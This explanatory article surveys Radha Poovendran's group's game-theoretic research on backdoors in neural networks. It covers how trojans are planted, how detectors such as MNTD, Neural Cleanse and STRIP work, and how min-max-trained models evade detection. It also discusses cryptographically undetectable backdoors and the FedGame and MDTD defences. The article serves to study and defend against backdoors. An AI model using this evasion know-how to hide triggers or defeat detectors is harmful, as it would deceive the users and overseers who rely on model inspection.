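# Radha Poovendran's game-theoretic work on trojans and backdoors in neural networks

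## Backdoors, the tests for them, and why the group treats detection as a game

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour trained into a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Radha Poovendran, an electrical engineer at the University of Washington, has studied with colleagues since 2022 how well anyone can detect a backdoor when the person who planted it knows about the detector. They use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on an opponent's decisions, to treat detection as a contest between the person hiding a backdoor and the person looking for it.

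### What a backdoor does and who can plant one

The usual example of a backdoor involves traffic signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to sort photographs of American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square about the size of a sticky note. The network's clean accuracy, measured on ordinary photographs, averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a clean model (one without a backdoor). Its attack success rate, the share of stop signs bearing the square that it labelled as speed limits, was 90.3%. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

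High accuracy on clean inputs is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. A buyer tests the model on a held-out set of correctly labelled examples and accepts it if enough answers are right, but those examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't activate the backdoor. A backdoor can still lower accuracy on some clean inputs. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average clean accuracy fell only to 87.1%, but accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer with a trustworthy model for comparison might have noticed the drop, but most buyers don't have one.

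Several parties in a model's supply chain can plant a backdoor. A data supplier can slip in mislabelled examples that carry the trigger, and a company that trains models for others controls the whole training process. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, adds rogue employees and strangers who post "improved" versions of public models. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, by Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), adds software libraries and hardware. Retraining a suspect model for a new purpose does not reliably remove a backdoor. After Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish ones, it reached 74.9% accuracy on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

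A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's aims, knowledge and powers. In the one Poovendran's group uses most, the attacker retrains a neural network and passes it on to a user who has only black-box access, meaning the user can see the network's outputs but not its weights or internal activity.

### Testing models and testing inputs

A model detector decides whether a whole model contains a backdoor, while an input detector decides whether a single input contains a trigger. A user runs a model detector once, before putting the model to use, but runs an input detector on every input while the model is in service. The input detector's task is easier in one respect, because the trigger is present in the input when an attacker uses the backdoor.

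Neural Cleanse is a model detector. For each label, it computes the smallest patch of pixels that would make the model assign that label to images of all other classes. If one label needs an abnormally small patch, the method flags the model and treats the patch as a reconstruction of the trigger.

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) run the same kind of search but penalise candidate triggers that are very large, scattered or placed over the main object, since these also turn up in clean models. They then rank the candidates by a new quality measure instead of size alone, which cuts false alarms.

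STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) detects inputs that contain a trigger by blending each incoming image with a series of other images and recording how the predicted label changes. A clean image of an 8 produces varied labels when mixed with other digits, but an 8 with a trigger keeps producing the attacker's label, so the lack of variation reveals the trigger.

The two kinds of test are less distinct in practice than in their definitions. *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) classifies STRIP as a model detector, although its designers built it to examine inputs. Averaging STRIP's scores over many inputs can convert it into a model detector, but a poor result for that version is weak evidence of how well STRIP works in its intended use.

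### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

The most important detector for the group's theory is Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which Xu, Wang and colleagues designed for defenders with black-box access in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019). MNTD relies on backdoored and clean models giving different outputs on some unusual inputs, even if they behave alike on ordinary ones. Nobody knows beforehand what the difference will look like, so the defender trains a second network to find it.

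The defender first needs example models. Xu and colleagues used 2% of a benchmark's training data to train 2,048 clean models, which differed only in their random starting weights, and 2,048 backdoored ones. They chose each backdoor trigger's shape, position, pattern and target label at random so that the collection would cover many possible attacks.

The defender starts with ten inputs of random noise, feeds them to every example model and records the probability each model assigns to each class. For a task with ten classes, this produces a list of 100 numbers for each model. A small classifier takes the list and returns a score for how suspicious the model is.

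Training then adjusts the classifier's weights θ and also the ten inputs X. In symbols, the defender minimises

Σᵢ L(C_θ(R_X(fᵢ)), bᵢ)

over both θ and X. Here fᵢ is an example model, R_X(fᵢ) is its list of outputs, C_θ is the classifier, bᵢ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and L is a penalty for wrong answers. The inputs begin as noise and end as probes that draw out the difference between the two groups. To examine an unknown model, the defender feeds it the ten finished probes and passes its outputs to the classifier.

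For handwritten digits, preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and each check afterwards took under three milliseconds. Detection worked even with crude example models. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the defender's clean models were right only 39% of the time, against 61% for clean models trained on the attacker's larger share of the data. The backdoored examples, however, seem essential. When Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on clean models alone, it did very well on electricity records but no better than guessing on film reviews.

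### Reading a detector's score

Researchers usually report such results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two backdoored models receive suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models receive 0.6 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, so the AUC is 0.75.

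An AUC of 1 means the detector is perfect, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing because its scores carry no information about which model has the backdoor. At an AUC of 0, the detector rates every clean model as more likely to be backdoored than every backdoored one. A defender who discovered this could reverse the verdicts and have a perfect detector. An attacker who drives the AUC to 0 has therefore fooled that detector as it stands, but has not made the backdoored model indistinguishable from a clean one.

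MNTD's average AUC was above 97% across tasks in vision, speech, electricity records and text. It also worked on attacks absent from its training examples. When the trigger shifted every class to the next instead of sending all inputs to one label, the AUC stayed above 98%. The AUC fell to between 81% and 90% when the suspect model had an architecture that the defender had never trained on. Several rival methods are listed as scoring "≤50%" on some tasks, so readers can't tell whether they were guessing or ranking the models backwards. Xu and colleagues warn that part of the comparison is unfair, since they had to adapt STRIP and one other method to a job neither was built for.

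### Attackers who know the test

All the scores above come from tests against attackers who ignored the detector, which is a weak test for a security tool. Once a detection method is public, an attacker can try models against it in private and release only one that passes. The backdoored models a defender meets in practice would then be the ones the detector misses, rather than a fair sample of all backdoored models.

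Xu and colleagues tested this on their own method. An adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in use and adjusts to it, could always get a backdoored model past plain MNTD with a negligible loss of clean accuracy and attack success. To counter this, they made part of the detector unpredictable. In the robust version, the defender sets the classifier's weights to random values, leaves them fixed and tunes only the probes, so an attacker who knows the whole design still doesn't know the weights. The example models can be reused, so drawing new weights for each inspection takes little extra work. Under attack, this version's AUC ranged from 76% to 97% across nine tasks, averaging about 89%.

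Sahabandu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the leading detectors assume a static attacker with no prior knowledge of the defence. This seems right about how those detectors are trained and usually scored, but it is too strong as a description of the literature, given the experiment just described. Gao and colleagues also tested STRIP against an attacker who tried to manipulate its measure of variation. The earlier work lacked a general account of where the exchange ends if both sides keep adjusting. If an attacker beats one version of a detector and the defender releases another, test results for either version can't show who has the advantage in the long run.

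One way to pose that question is as a min-max game, in which one player tries to make a quantity small and the other tries to make it large. Suppose one person hides a coin in one of two drawers and another may open only one drawer. The quantity is the chance of finding the coin. A seeker who always opens the left drawer will always find the coin if the hider always puts it there, but will never find it once the hider learns the habit. If both choose at random, the chance is one half, and neither can improve on that by changing only their own strategy. A pair of strategies with this property is called an equilibrium.

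In the backdoor version the attacker chooses a backdoored model a, the defender chooses a detector d, and V(a, d) measures how well the detector tells that model from a clean one. The attacker looks for the choice that achieves

min over a, max over d, of V(a, d),

which is the model that leaves even the best-adjusted detector with the least success. The attacker's choice has limits, since the model must still classify ordinary inputs correctly and respond to the trigger. If some model meets those demands and also gives outputs distributed exactly like a clean model's, then no detector that relies on those outputs can do better than an AUC of 0.5. An AUC near 0 would point to something less final: a detector that has lost one round and could recover by retraining.

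An equilibrium applies only to the players and moves defined in the game. If the defender can inspect the weights, or draws part of the test at random after the attacker has committed to a model, that is a different game and may have a different result.

### The group and its earlier games

Poovendran came to this framing from network security. In 2016 the US Department of Defense gave a team under Poovendran $7.5 million to study advanced persistent threats, in which intruders enter an organisation's network and stay there unnoticed for long periods. Poovendran told GeekWire that "the interactions are essentially a game played between the system and adversary", because each keeps trying to outsmart the other, and added that the economic game theory behind most models works badly for this purpose. In the games that followed, the defender tags suspicious flows of information inside a computer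 system and checks them at chosen points. Checking everything would slow the system too much, so the defender must decide where to look while the intruder decides which route to take. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Detecting Advanced Persistent Threats* (Sahabandu, 2023), a doctoral thesis that Poovendran supervised, works out equilibria for a series of such games. The later ones allow for false alarms and missed attacks, and in one of them the error rates are unknown, so an algorithm has to learn the equilibrium strategies by repeated play. Unlike these games, the backdoor game does not penalise the detector for the effort of looking, and the two sides compete over whether any detectable trace of the backdoor remains.

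Poovendran founded the University of Washington's Network Security Lab in 2001, according to The Spokesman-Review's *University of Washington team gets $7.5 million to stop cyberattacks*, and chaired the department of electrical and computer engineering from 2015 to 2019. Dinuka Sahabandu, Arezoo Rajabi and Luyao Niu worked on the backdoor papers there, and Bhaskar Ramasubramanian worked on them at Western Washington University. Bo Li, then at the University of Illinois, co-wrote both *Game of Trojans* papers and the MNTD paper. Xiaojun Xu, the first author of MNTD, joined for the second *Game of Trojans* paper, so two of the detector's designers worked on defeating it.

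The group first set a backdoored model against an MNTD-style detector in a min-max problem in March 2022, in the mainly experimental paper *Trojan Horse Training for Breaking Defenses against Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning* (Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022). In July, *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues, 2022) recast the contest as a two-player game and offered a proof that the attacker wins. The February 2024 paper of the same name still focused on the game and extended the experiments to Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR. Between and after these papers, members of the group and their collaborators also worked on defences, including FedGame for models that many parties train jointly, MDTD for classifiers of images, audio or graphs (data about items and the links between them), and CleanGen for language models. They also worked on BadChain, an attack on the step-by-step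 reasoning of language models.

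## The game between the trojan inserter and the detector

The two *Game of Trojans* papers set an attacker with a backdoored model against a detector whose owner has a clean model for comparison. Both models receive random inputs, and for each input a model outputs z, a list of probabilities with one entry per class. Let q_T be the distribution of the backdoored model's outputs (how often each possible output occurs) and q_C the distribution of the clean model's. Given an output z, the detector returns h(z), its estimate of the probability that z came from the clean model.

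### The best detector and the value of the game

The defender adjusts h to make the following quantity as large as possible:

V = E[log(1 − h(z)), z drawn from q_T] + E[log h(z), z drawn from q_C]

E stands for an average. The first term rises when the detector gives low scores to outputs of the backdoored model, and the second rises when it gives high scores to clean ones. A detector that was always right and certain would reach 0, the highest possible value. One that always returned 0.5 would get log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.386.

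The attacker wants V to be small but also needs a model that works. Sahabandu and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the attacker's side of the game, one for mistakes on ordinary inputs and one for inputs with the trigger that fail to produce the attacker's label. The defender can ignore both penalties because the detector does not affect them.

Suppose the backdoored model stays fixed while the defender looks for the best detector. Each possible output z contributes q_T(z) log(1 − h(z)) + q_C(z) log h(z) to V, and the defender can choose h(z) separately for each z. Setting the derivative to zero gives

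h*(z) = q_C(z) / (q_T(z) + q_C(z)).

If the two models receive equally many inputs, this is the share of all occurrences of z that come from the clean model. Substituting h* back into V gives the most the defender can achieve against that backdoored model:

−log 4 + 2 · JSD(q_T, q_C)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2 when they have no outputs in common. In the second case, the total is 0 and detection is perfect. The divergence is never negative, so the attacker does best by making q_T equal q_C. Then h*(z) is ½ for every output, the value of the game is −log 4, and even the best detector can only guess.

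The argument comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained one network to produce imitation data and a second to tell it from real data. In the backdoor version, the backdoored model replaces the imitating network and the clean model supplies the real data. The 2024 proof by Sahabandu and colleagues omits the constant −log 4, which does not change where the minimum lies.

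The proof shows that the detector's scores carry no information at the optimum. The 2022 paper describes this result as the attacker winning "with probability one", but this does not mean that every backdoored model passes inspection. A defender who tossed a coin for every model would still flag half of the backdoored ones, along with half of the clean ones.

### An example with two outputs

Suppose a model can give only two outputs, A and B. The clean model gives each half the time, so q_C = (0.5, 0.5), while the backdoored model gives A nine times in ten, so q_T = (0.9, 0.1). The best detector's scores are

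- h*(A) = 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.36
- h*(B) = 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.83.

A defender who sees one output should therefore guess that the model is backdoored if the output is A and clean if it is B. This rule correctly classifies 90% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones, for an accuracy of 0.70 if both kinds are equally common. The result agrees with a general formula in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024), in which the best possible accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance. Here that distance is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

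The AUC is also 0.70. If a backdoored model and a clean model each produce one output, the backdoored model looks more suspicious when it gives A and the clean one gives B, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The outputs match with probability 0.50, and half of those ties count as correct, adding 0.25.

The value of the game in this example is about −1.18, only slightly above the −1.39 of pure guessing. But even when the attacker gets close to the clean distribution, the defender can detect the trojan more reliably by collecting more outputs. With ten independent outputs from the same model, the defender's best accuracy rises from 70% to about 94%. If q_T and q_C were identical, even a thousand outputs would leave it at 50%.

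### What the theorem assumes

The detector in the proof receives outputs without the inputs that produced them. Suppose half the random inputs are dark and half are bright. The clean model answers A to dark inputs and B to bright ones, and the backdoored model does the reverse. Both answer A half the time, so q_T = q_C, but a detector that knew the inputs could tell the models apart. MNTD, the detector that trains a classifier on example models, has this information because it sends every model the same tuned probes and reads the answers in a fixed order. Sahabandu and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their detector classifies single outputs, while MNTD classifies whole models. The theorem could cover MNTD if z stood for all the answers together and q_T and q_C described whole populations of models, but the attacker would then have to match much more.

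The attacker must also know how the defender draws the random inputs, including their mean and spread. The 2022 paper leaves open what happens when the attacker knows less.

The most demanding assumption, made in the last step of the proof, is that the attacker can minimise V independently of its two penalties. V depends only on the model's behaviour on random inputs, and the penalties depend only on its behaviour on real data, but the same weights determine both. The step therefore holds only if the network is flexible enough to copy the clean model on random inputs while keeping the backdoor and its accuracy. If it isn't, the attacker's best choice is a compromise in which q_T and q_C differ, and the defender keeps some advantage. Sahabandu and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to the very large number of weights in a modern network, which makes it plausible but does not prove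 it. They also argue that a detector with fewer weights than the model will be unable to keep up, but the proof does not use this argument, since it allows the detector to be any function.

Finally, training has to reach the optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that it does if both networks have enough capacity, the detecting network reaches its best state at every step, and the other network changes only slightly each time. They added that real networks have no such guarantee.

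The theorem doesn't cover two sources of evidence that lie outside the game. One is the inputs a model receives while in use, since random inputs practically never contain the trigger. The other is the model's internals. The 2022 paper suggests that defenders could improve detection by comparing the inner layers of a suspect model with those of a clean one, since two models can produce the same final outputs and still differ in their inner layers.

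### What the experiments measured

The min-max training of Rajabi and colleagues, the precursor to both papers, had already cut the accuracy of an MNTD-style detector from above 96% to 0%.

In 2022, Sahabandu and colleagues tested the game on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT (satellite photographs of land). They reported 100% evasion on all three, and the detector's scores were about 0.5 for both clean and backdoored models, as the theorem predicts. On CIFAR-10, however, the detector also missed an ordinary backdoor that wasn't designed to evade it, so the evasion there can't be credited to the attacker's strategy. The researchers suggest that a detector tuned against the evasive model may perform poorly against others. On MNIST, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.1% for a clean model to 95.4% for the evasive one, but it changed little on the other two datasets.

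The 2024 experiments are a harder test because the opponent is MNTD itself. Sahabandu and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and SpeechCommand (one-second recordings of spoken commands), each with an opaque and a semi-transparent trigger. The attacker and the detector took turns for 20 rounds. The researchers then measured the AUC twice, once with the detector from the previous round, so that the attacker had moved last, and once after the detector had retrained.

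| Data and trigger | AUC, ordinary backdoor | AUC, attacker last | AUC, defender last | Clean accuracy, ordinary → evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, opaque | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| MNIST, semi-transparent | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, opaque | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, semi-transparent | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.59 → 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100, opaque | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.48 → 0.45 |
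| CIFAR-100, semi-transparent | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| SpeechCommand, opaque | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.83 → 0.75 |
| SpeechCommand, semi-transparent | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.74 |

MNTD separated ordinary backdoored models from clean ones almost perfectly. Its AUC fell to between 0 and 0.04 when the attacker moved last, and was between 0.62 and 0.88 in seven of the eight settings when the defender moved last.

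The theorem predicts an AUC of 0.5 whoever moves last, but none of the sixteen results against the evasive models falls between 0.3 and 0.6. In all eight settings the defender did better after one more round of retraining, so play had not reached an equilibrium by round 20, although Sahabandu and colleagues describe the end of the game as one. The results suggest that whoever moves last has an advantage. The AUCs of 0 are consistent with this, because the attacker had pushed the model's outputs past the clean ones, to the side that the old detector scored as safest, and a retrained detector could usually still find the difference.

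The AUC of 0.28 on SpeechCommand needs a different explanation. Retraining must have failed to find the best possible detector, which never has an AUC below 0.5 because any detector that scored lower could be improved by reversing its verdicts. The paper gives one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so it is hard to know whether this was a fluke.

If the last mover does have the advantage, the attacker has it against a detector that is public and fixed. A defender can retrain the detector after the release, but the retrained detectors in these experiments had learned from models made by the same evasive method, which a real defender would have to know or guess. MNTD's robust version, which uses fresh random weights for each inspection, is an easier way for the defender to move last.

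Evading detection also lowered clean accuracy on SpeechCommand from 0.83 to about 0.75, a drop that a buyer with a reference figure for the task would probably notice. On MNIST, clean accuracy barely changed. In its work on the MDTD defence, the group also found that evasion had drawbacks for the attacker.

Sahabandu and colleagues also report results against Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR, and conclude that the attack's success is largely independent of the detection method. The evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion. None of the three detectors was part of the game, and these results don't test the theorem. To evade the detectors, the researchers switched to a kind of backdoor that such detectors were not designed to find. AUCs fell from 0.57–0.93 to 0.50–0.67 for Neural Cleanse, from 0.64–0.92 to 0.22–0.59 for STRIP and from 0.67–0.91 to 0.52–0.67 for TABOR. The comparison doesn't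 include a backdoor with the same change but no min-max training, so readers can't tell whether the training contributed anything.

### Whether poisoning more data has diminishing returns

Both papers also claim that each additional poisoned training example helps the attacker less than the one before, so a small number is enough. They express this diminishing benefit through supermodularity. A loss that depends on a set of examples is supermodular if adding an example to a small set lowers the loss at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one.

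The 2022 proof concerns a single number, the poisoned fraction α of the data, and not a set of examples. Sahabandu and colleagues hold the model's weights fixed and replace the attacker's loss with an upper bound of the form

A/α + B/(1 − α),

where A and B are positive constants that depend on the model's errors with and without the trigger. The second derivative is positive, and from this they conclude that the bound is supermodular. For a function of one variable, this only means that it is convex, or curves upwards. Convexity of an upper bound reveals little about the loss itself, particularly when the weights would in fact change with every new value of α. If A and B are equal, the bound is lowest when the attacker poisons half the data, whereas the measured loss levelled off at a small fraction of that. The bound therefore doesn't explain the measurements.

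The 2024 paper again considers sets of examples. Its Theorem A.4 states that the total loss is supermodular if adding a new example to any set lowers the loss at least as much as adding it to a larger set containing the first. This condition is the definition of supermodularity, so the theorem is circular and does not show that the loss meets it. An earlier lemma, adapted from other researchers' work, gives some support for supermodularity in the part of the loss that concerns inputs with the trigger, but Sahabandu and colleagues note that the lemma does not extend to the total loss.

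The remaining evidence is the loss curves, which flatten in both papers as the poisoned fraction grows. This makes diminishing returns believable as an observation about these datasets. But the 2024 paper's guarantee that its method of choosing examples is close to optimal requires diminishing returns to hold for every pair of sets, and a curve of total loss isn't enough to check that.

### Other formal results on detectability

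In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to reach a stronger conclusion about hidden backdoors. They showed how to add a backdoor to any classifier so that a defender with black-box access and realistic computing power can't find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ, even when free to choose which inputs to test. The proof relies on the security of digital signatures and doesn't require training to reach an optimum. For two particular training methods, both based on random features, they also built backdoors that remain undetectable to someone who has the weights and the training data. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee detection, although these backdoors were deliberately built using cryptography, and the result doesn't show that ordinary backdoors are equally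 well hidden.

Pichler and colleagues prove that no single detector can work against every attacker who poisons training data if the data can take infinitely many values. Any detector that does not know the attack does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor. With finitely many values, the required training set is so large that universal detection is feasible only for the smallest tables of data. They fix the detector first and then consider the worst attack against it, so the attacker moves last by assumption. They stress that detection can still succeed against particular kinds of attack.

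Defenders do better if they examine inputs while the model is running. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the attacker chooses an original function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and must then change the function's answer on that trigger while changing at most a fraction ε of all answers. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look identical.

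The defence relies on the backdoor changing few of the function's answers. The defender collects a small random sample of answers, which probably includes none of the altered ones, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspect input. A prediction that differs from the function's actual answer is a sign of a backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. With unlimited computing power, the chance of error goes to zero exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of functions can label in every possible way. Large networks have a large d, so for them the guarantee covers only backdoors that change very few answers. Christiano and colleagues also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the very broad class of polynomial-size circuits.

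A recent result limits what an attacker can hide from a defender who has already collected examples of the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors in which the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned data. If the attacker's training procedure can teach the model that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. In experiments on four language models, the attacker could plant a rule that was easy to learn, and the defender could reconstruct it. Neither succeeded with a rule that was cryptographically hard to learn. The argument also seems to apply to a min-max attacker if the trigger rule reaches the model only through labels. But reconstructing a trigger is a different task from detecting a backdoor, and a defender who doesn't yet suspect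 the model is unlikely to have the examples.

Tests from 2025 show no settled winner between attackers and detectors. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), Neural Cleanse caught most of the backdoored models until the attacker adapted to it. *TED-LaST* (2025) rebuilds its designers' earlier input detector to withstand adaptive attackers.

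## Defences designed for attackers who adapt

In the detection game, the defender sees only a finished model's outputs on random inputs. In 2023 Poovendran's group and its collaborators published two defences that use more information. FedGame protects a model while many parties are still training it, and MDTD inspects each input after a model is deployed.

### Federated learning and the FedGame server

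In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, the changes it made to the weights. The server then applies the average of the updates to the shared model.

Because the server never sees the data, a client can train on mislabelled examples that carry a trigger, and its update alone can be enough to put the backdoor into the averaged model. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, studied a variant without a server, in which 16 participants exchanged models with their neighbours. A single attacker raised the average attack success rate in the other participants' models above 60%.

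Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *FedGame*, model the training as a min-max game between the server and an attacker who controls some of the clients. The server gives each client i a "genuine score" pᵢ between 0 and 1 and uses it to weight that client's update gᵢ:

new model = old model + η · (Σ pᵢgᵢ) / (Σ pᵢ),

where η is the size of the step. The attacker wants high scores for the compromised clients and low ones for the rest, but also wants to poison a large fraction rᵢ of each compromised client's data. The server tries to make the following quantity small and the attacker tries to make it large:

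Σ pᵢ (compromised) − Σ pⱼ (honest) + λ Σ rᵢ (compromised).

The number λ sets how much the attacker values poisoning relative to a good score. More poisoning strengthens the backdoor but usually lowers the score.

The server doesn't know which clients are compromised, so it can't calculate this quantity. Instead, it builds a trial model from the plain average of all updates, which will contain the backdoor if the attack is working. It then runs a trigger-recovery method (Neural Cleanse by default) on the trial model to reconstruct the trigger and the attacker's label. It adds the recovered trigger to a small set of clean images and runs each client's model on them. A client's score is one minus the share of these images that its model assigns to the attacker's label.

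Suppose four clients propose changes to a single weight. Three honest ones propose +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3, and a compromised one proposes +3.0. A plain average gives +0.9. If the honest clients score 0.9 each and the compromised one 0.05, the weighted average is

(0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 3.0) / (3 × 0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 0.25,

close to the +0.2 that the honest clients would have produced alone. A low score doesn't limit the size of an update, however. A proposal of +30 with the same score would move the weight by about 0.74, so the score has to fall almost to zero. In the experiments it did so within a few rounds.

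### What the FedGame theorem guarantees

Jia and colleagues prove that the shared model's weights stay within a fixed distance of those that FedGame would have produced without an attack. The proof assumes that

- the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least μ, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most L
- no training example produces a gradient larger than M
- the attack changes each client's share of the average by at most a fraction r, where r is the sum of the poisoned fractions over all compromised clients
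- M times the weighted sum of those fractions never exceeds a number γ, which is less than μ/2, and the step size η is small enough.

After many rounds, the distance is then at most

[√(2ηγ(1 + ηL + 2ηγ)) + 2ηrM] / [1 − √(1 − ημ + 2ηγ + η²L² + 2η²Lγ)].

This falls to zero as the amount of poisoning does. But neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the theorem doesn't cover the models in the paper's experiments.

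The assumption about shares also makes the theorem uninformative when the server shuts an attacker out completely. When FedGame works as intended, a compromised client's share drops to zero, and the assumption allows this 100% change only if r is at least 1. The theorem's bound is then at least 2M/μ, but the limits on curvature and gradients already imply that any two permitted models are no further apart than that. With six compromised clients, as in the main experiments, r reaches 1 once each of them poisons a sixth of its data, so the case for FedGame rests on its experimental results.

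### How FedGame performed

Jia and colleagues trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients, six of which the attacker controlled. The table shows the results when the data is spread evenly among clients and the attack enlarges the compromised clients' updates.

| Defence | What the server does | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
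| None (no attack) | Averages the updates | 9.7% | 8.4% | 81.1% |
| None | Averages the updates | 100.0% | 99.8% | 80.5% |
| Krum | Keeps the update closest to its neighbours | 100.0% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 100.0% | 99.8% | 80.2% |
| Norm clipping | Limits the size of each update | 98.5% | 99.9% | 80.4% |
| Differential privacy | Limits the size and adds noise | 99.5% | 99.6% | 43.2% |
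| DeepSight | Groups similar models and removes suspicious ones | 20.0% | 98.6% | 76.8% |
| FLTrust | Compares updates with one from its own clean data | 16.0% | 99.5% | 75.7% |
| FedGame | Tests each client's model with the recovered trigger | 9.7% | 8.9% | 74.8% |

With FedGame, the attack's success rate was about 10% on both datasets. This is the lowest achievable rate, because a clean model also gives the attacker's label to roughly a tenth of the images.

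FedGame's lead comes partly from the test setting, in which the attacker controls 60% of clients, because Krum, the median and DeepSight all rely on an honest majority. FLTrust is a fairer comparison because it also uses clean data held by the server, and on MNIST it did almost as well. When the attack split the trigger among clients, its success rate on MNIST was 10.0% against FLTrust and 9.6% against FedGame. On CIFAR-10 it was 66.6% against FLTrust and 8.8% against FedGame. With 80% of clients compromised on MNIST, FLTrust failed completely, while attack success against FedGame was 9.8%.

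With FedGame, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was six to eight points lower than in training without an attack. The defence needs little clean data. On MNIST, attack success was still only 9.7% when the server had 1% as many examples as the clients. The server's images can even come from another subject, such as traffic signs for CIFAR-10, because the test only checks whether the recovered trigger changes their labels.

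The attackers in these tests adjusted how much data they poisoned. Attack success rose only to 12.4% when they also optimised the trigger's pattern, and was 13.2% when the server cut trigger recovery to a fifth of its usual steps. However, none of the attackers tried to make the trigger hard to recover, and the whole defence depends on recovering it. A server that recovers the wrong trigger could give compromised clients high scores.

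### MDTD and the distance to the decision boundary

MDTD, the Multi-Domain Trojan Detector (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023), detects inputs that contain a trigger, for users who have received a finished model and lack the resources to retrain it. It is based on the idea that inputs with a trigger tend to lie farther than clean ones from the model's decision boundary, the border between inputs that receive different labels. A little noise may change the label of an ordinary photograph, but one with a strong trigger keeps the attacker's label under much more noise.

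They checked this by estimating each input's certified radius, the radius of the largest ball around it in which the model's label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.015 for clean images and 0.875 for images with a white square, the trigger named after BadNets. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, one of the six trigger types was an exception. Signs with this nearly invisible trigger averaged 0.239, less than the 0.308 for clean signs. Radii for clean signs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.326, so distance alone can't separate the groups cleanly.

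Exact radii take too long to compute, so MDTD searches for the smallest change δ that makes the model alter its label. In symbols, it minimises

−L(f(x + δ), y) + λ‖δ‖,

where f is the model, x the input, y its label and L the loss. The first term rewards changes that lead to a wrong label, and the second penalises large ones. A user who has the weights can follow the gradient, either in one step or in several small ones. A user with black-box access can apply HopSkipJump, a method that locates the boundary from the model's outputs alone.

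The user sets the threshold without seeing a trigger. They measure the distances of a few hundred clean inputs, calculate the mean m and standard deviation σ, and flag any new input whose distance differs from m by more than ασ. If the distances follow a bell curve, α = √2 · erfc⁻¹(γ) gives a false-alarm rate of γ, where erfc is the complementary error function. A 15% false-alarm rate gives α ≈ 1.44. With a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the user would then flag distances above about 0.158 or below about 0.042.

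Real distances only roughly follow a bell curve. On speech recordings, the false-alarm rate was 20% to 22%, against a target of 15%. The paper also gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, but the proof has a sign error. The stated bound falls as an input gets farther from the user's clean examples, whereas the proof's inequalities imply that it should rise.

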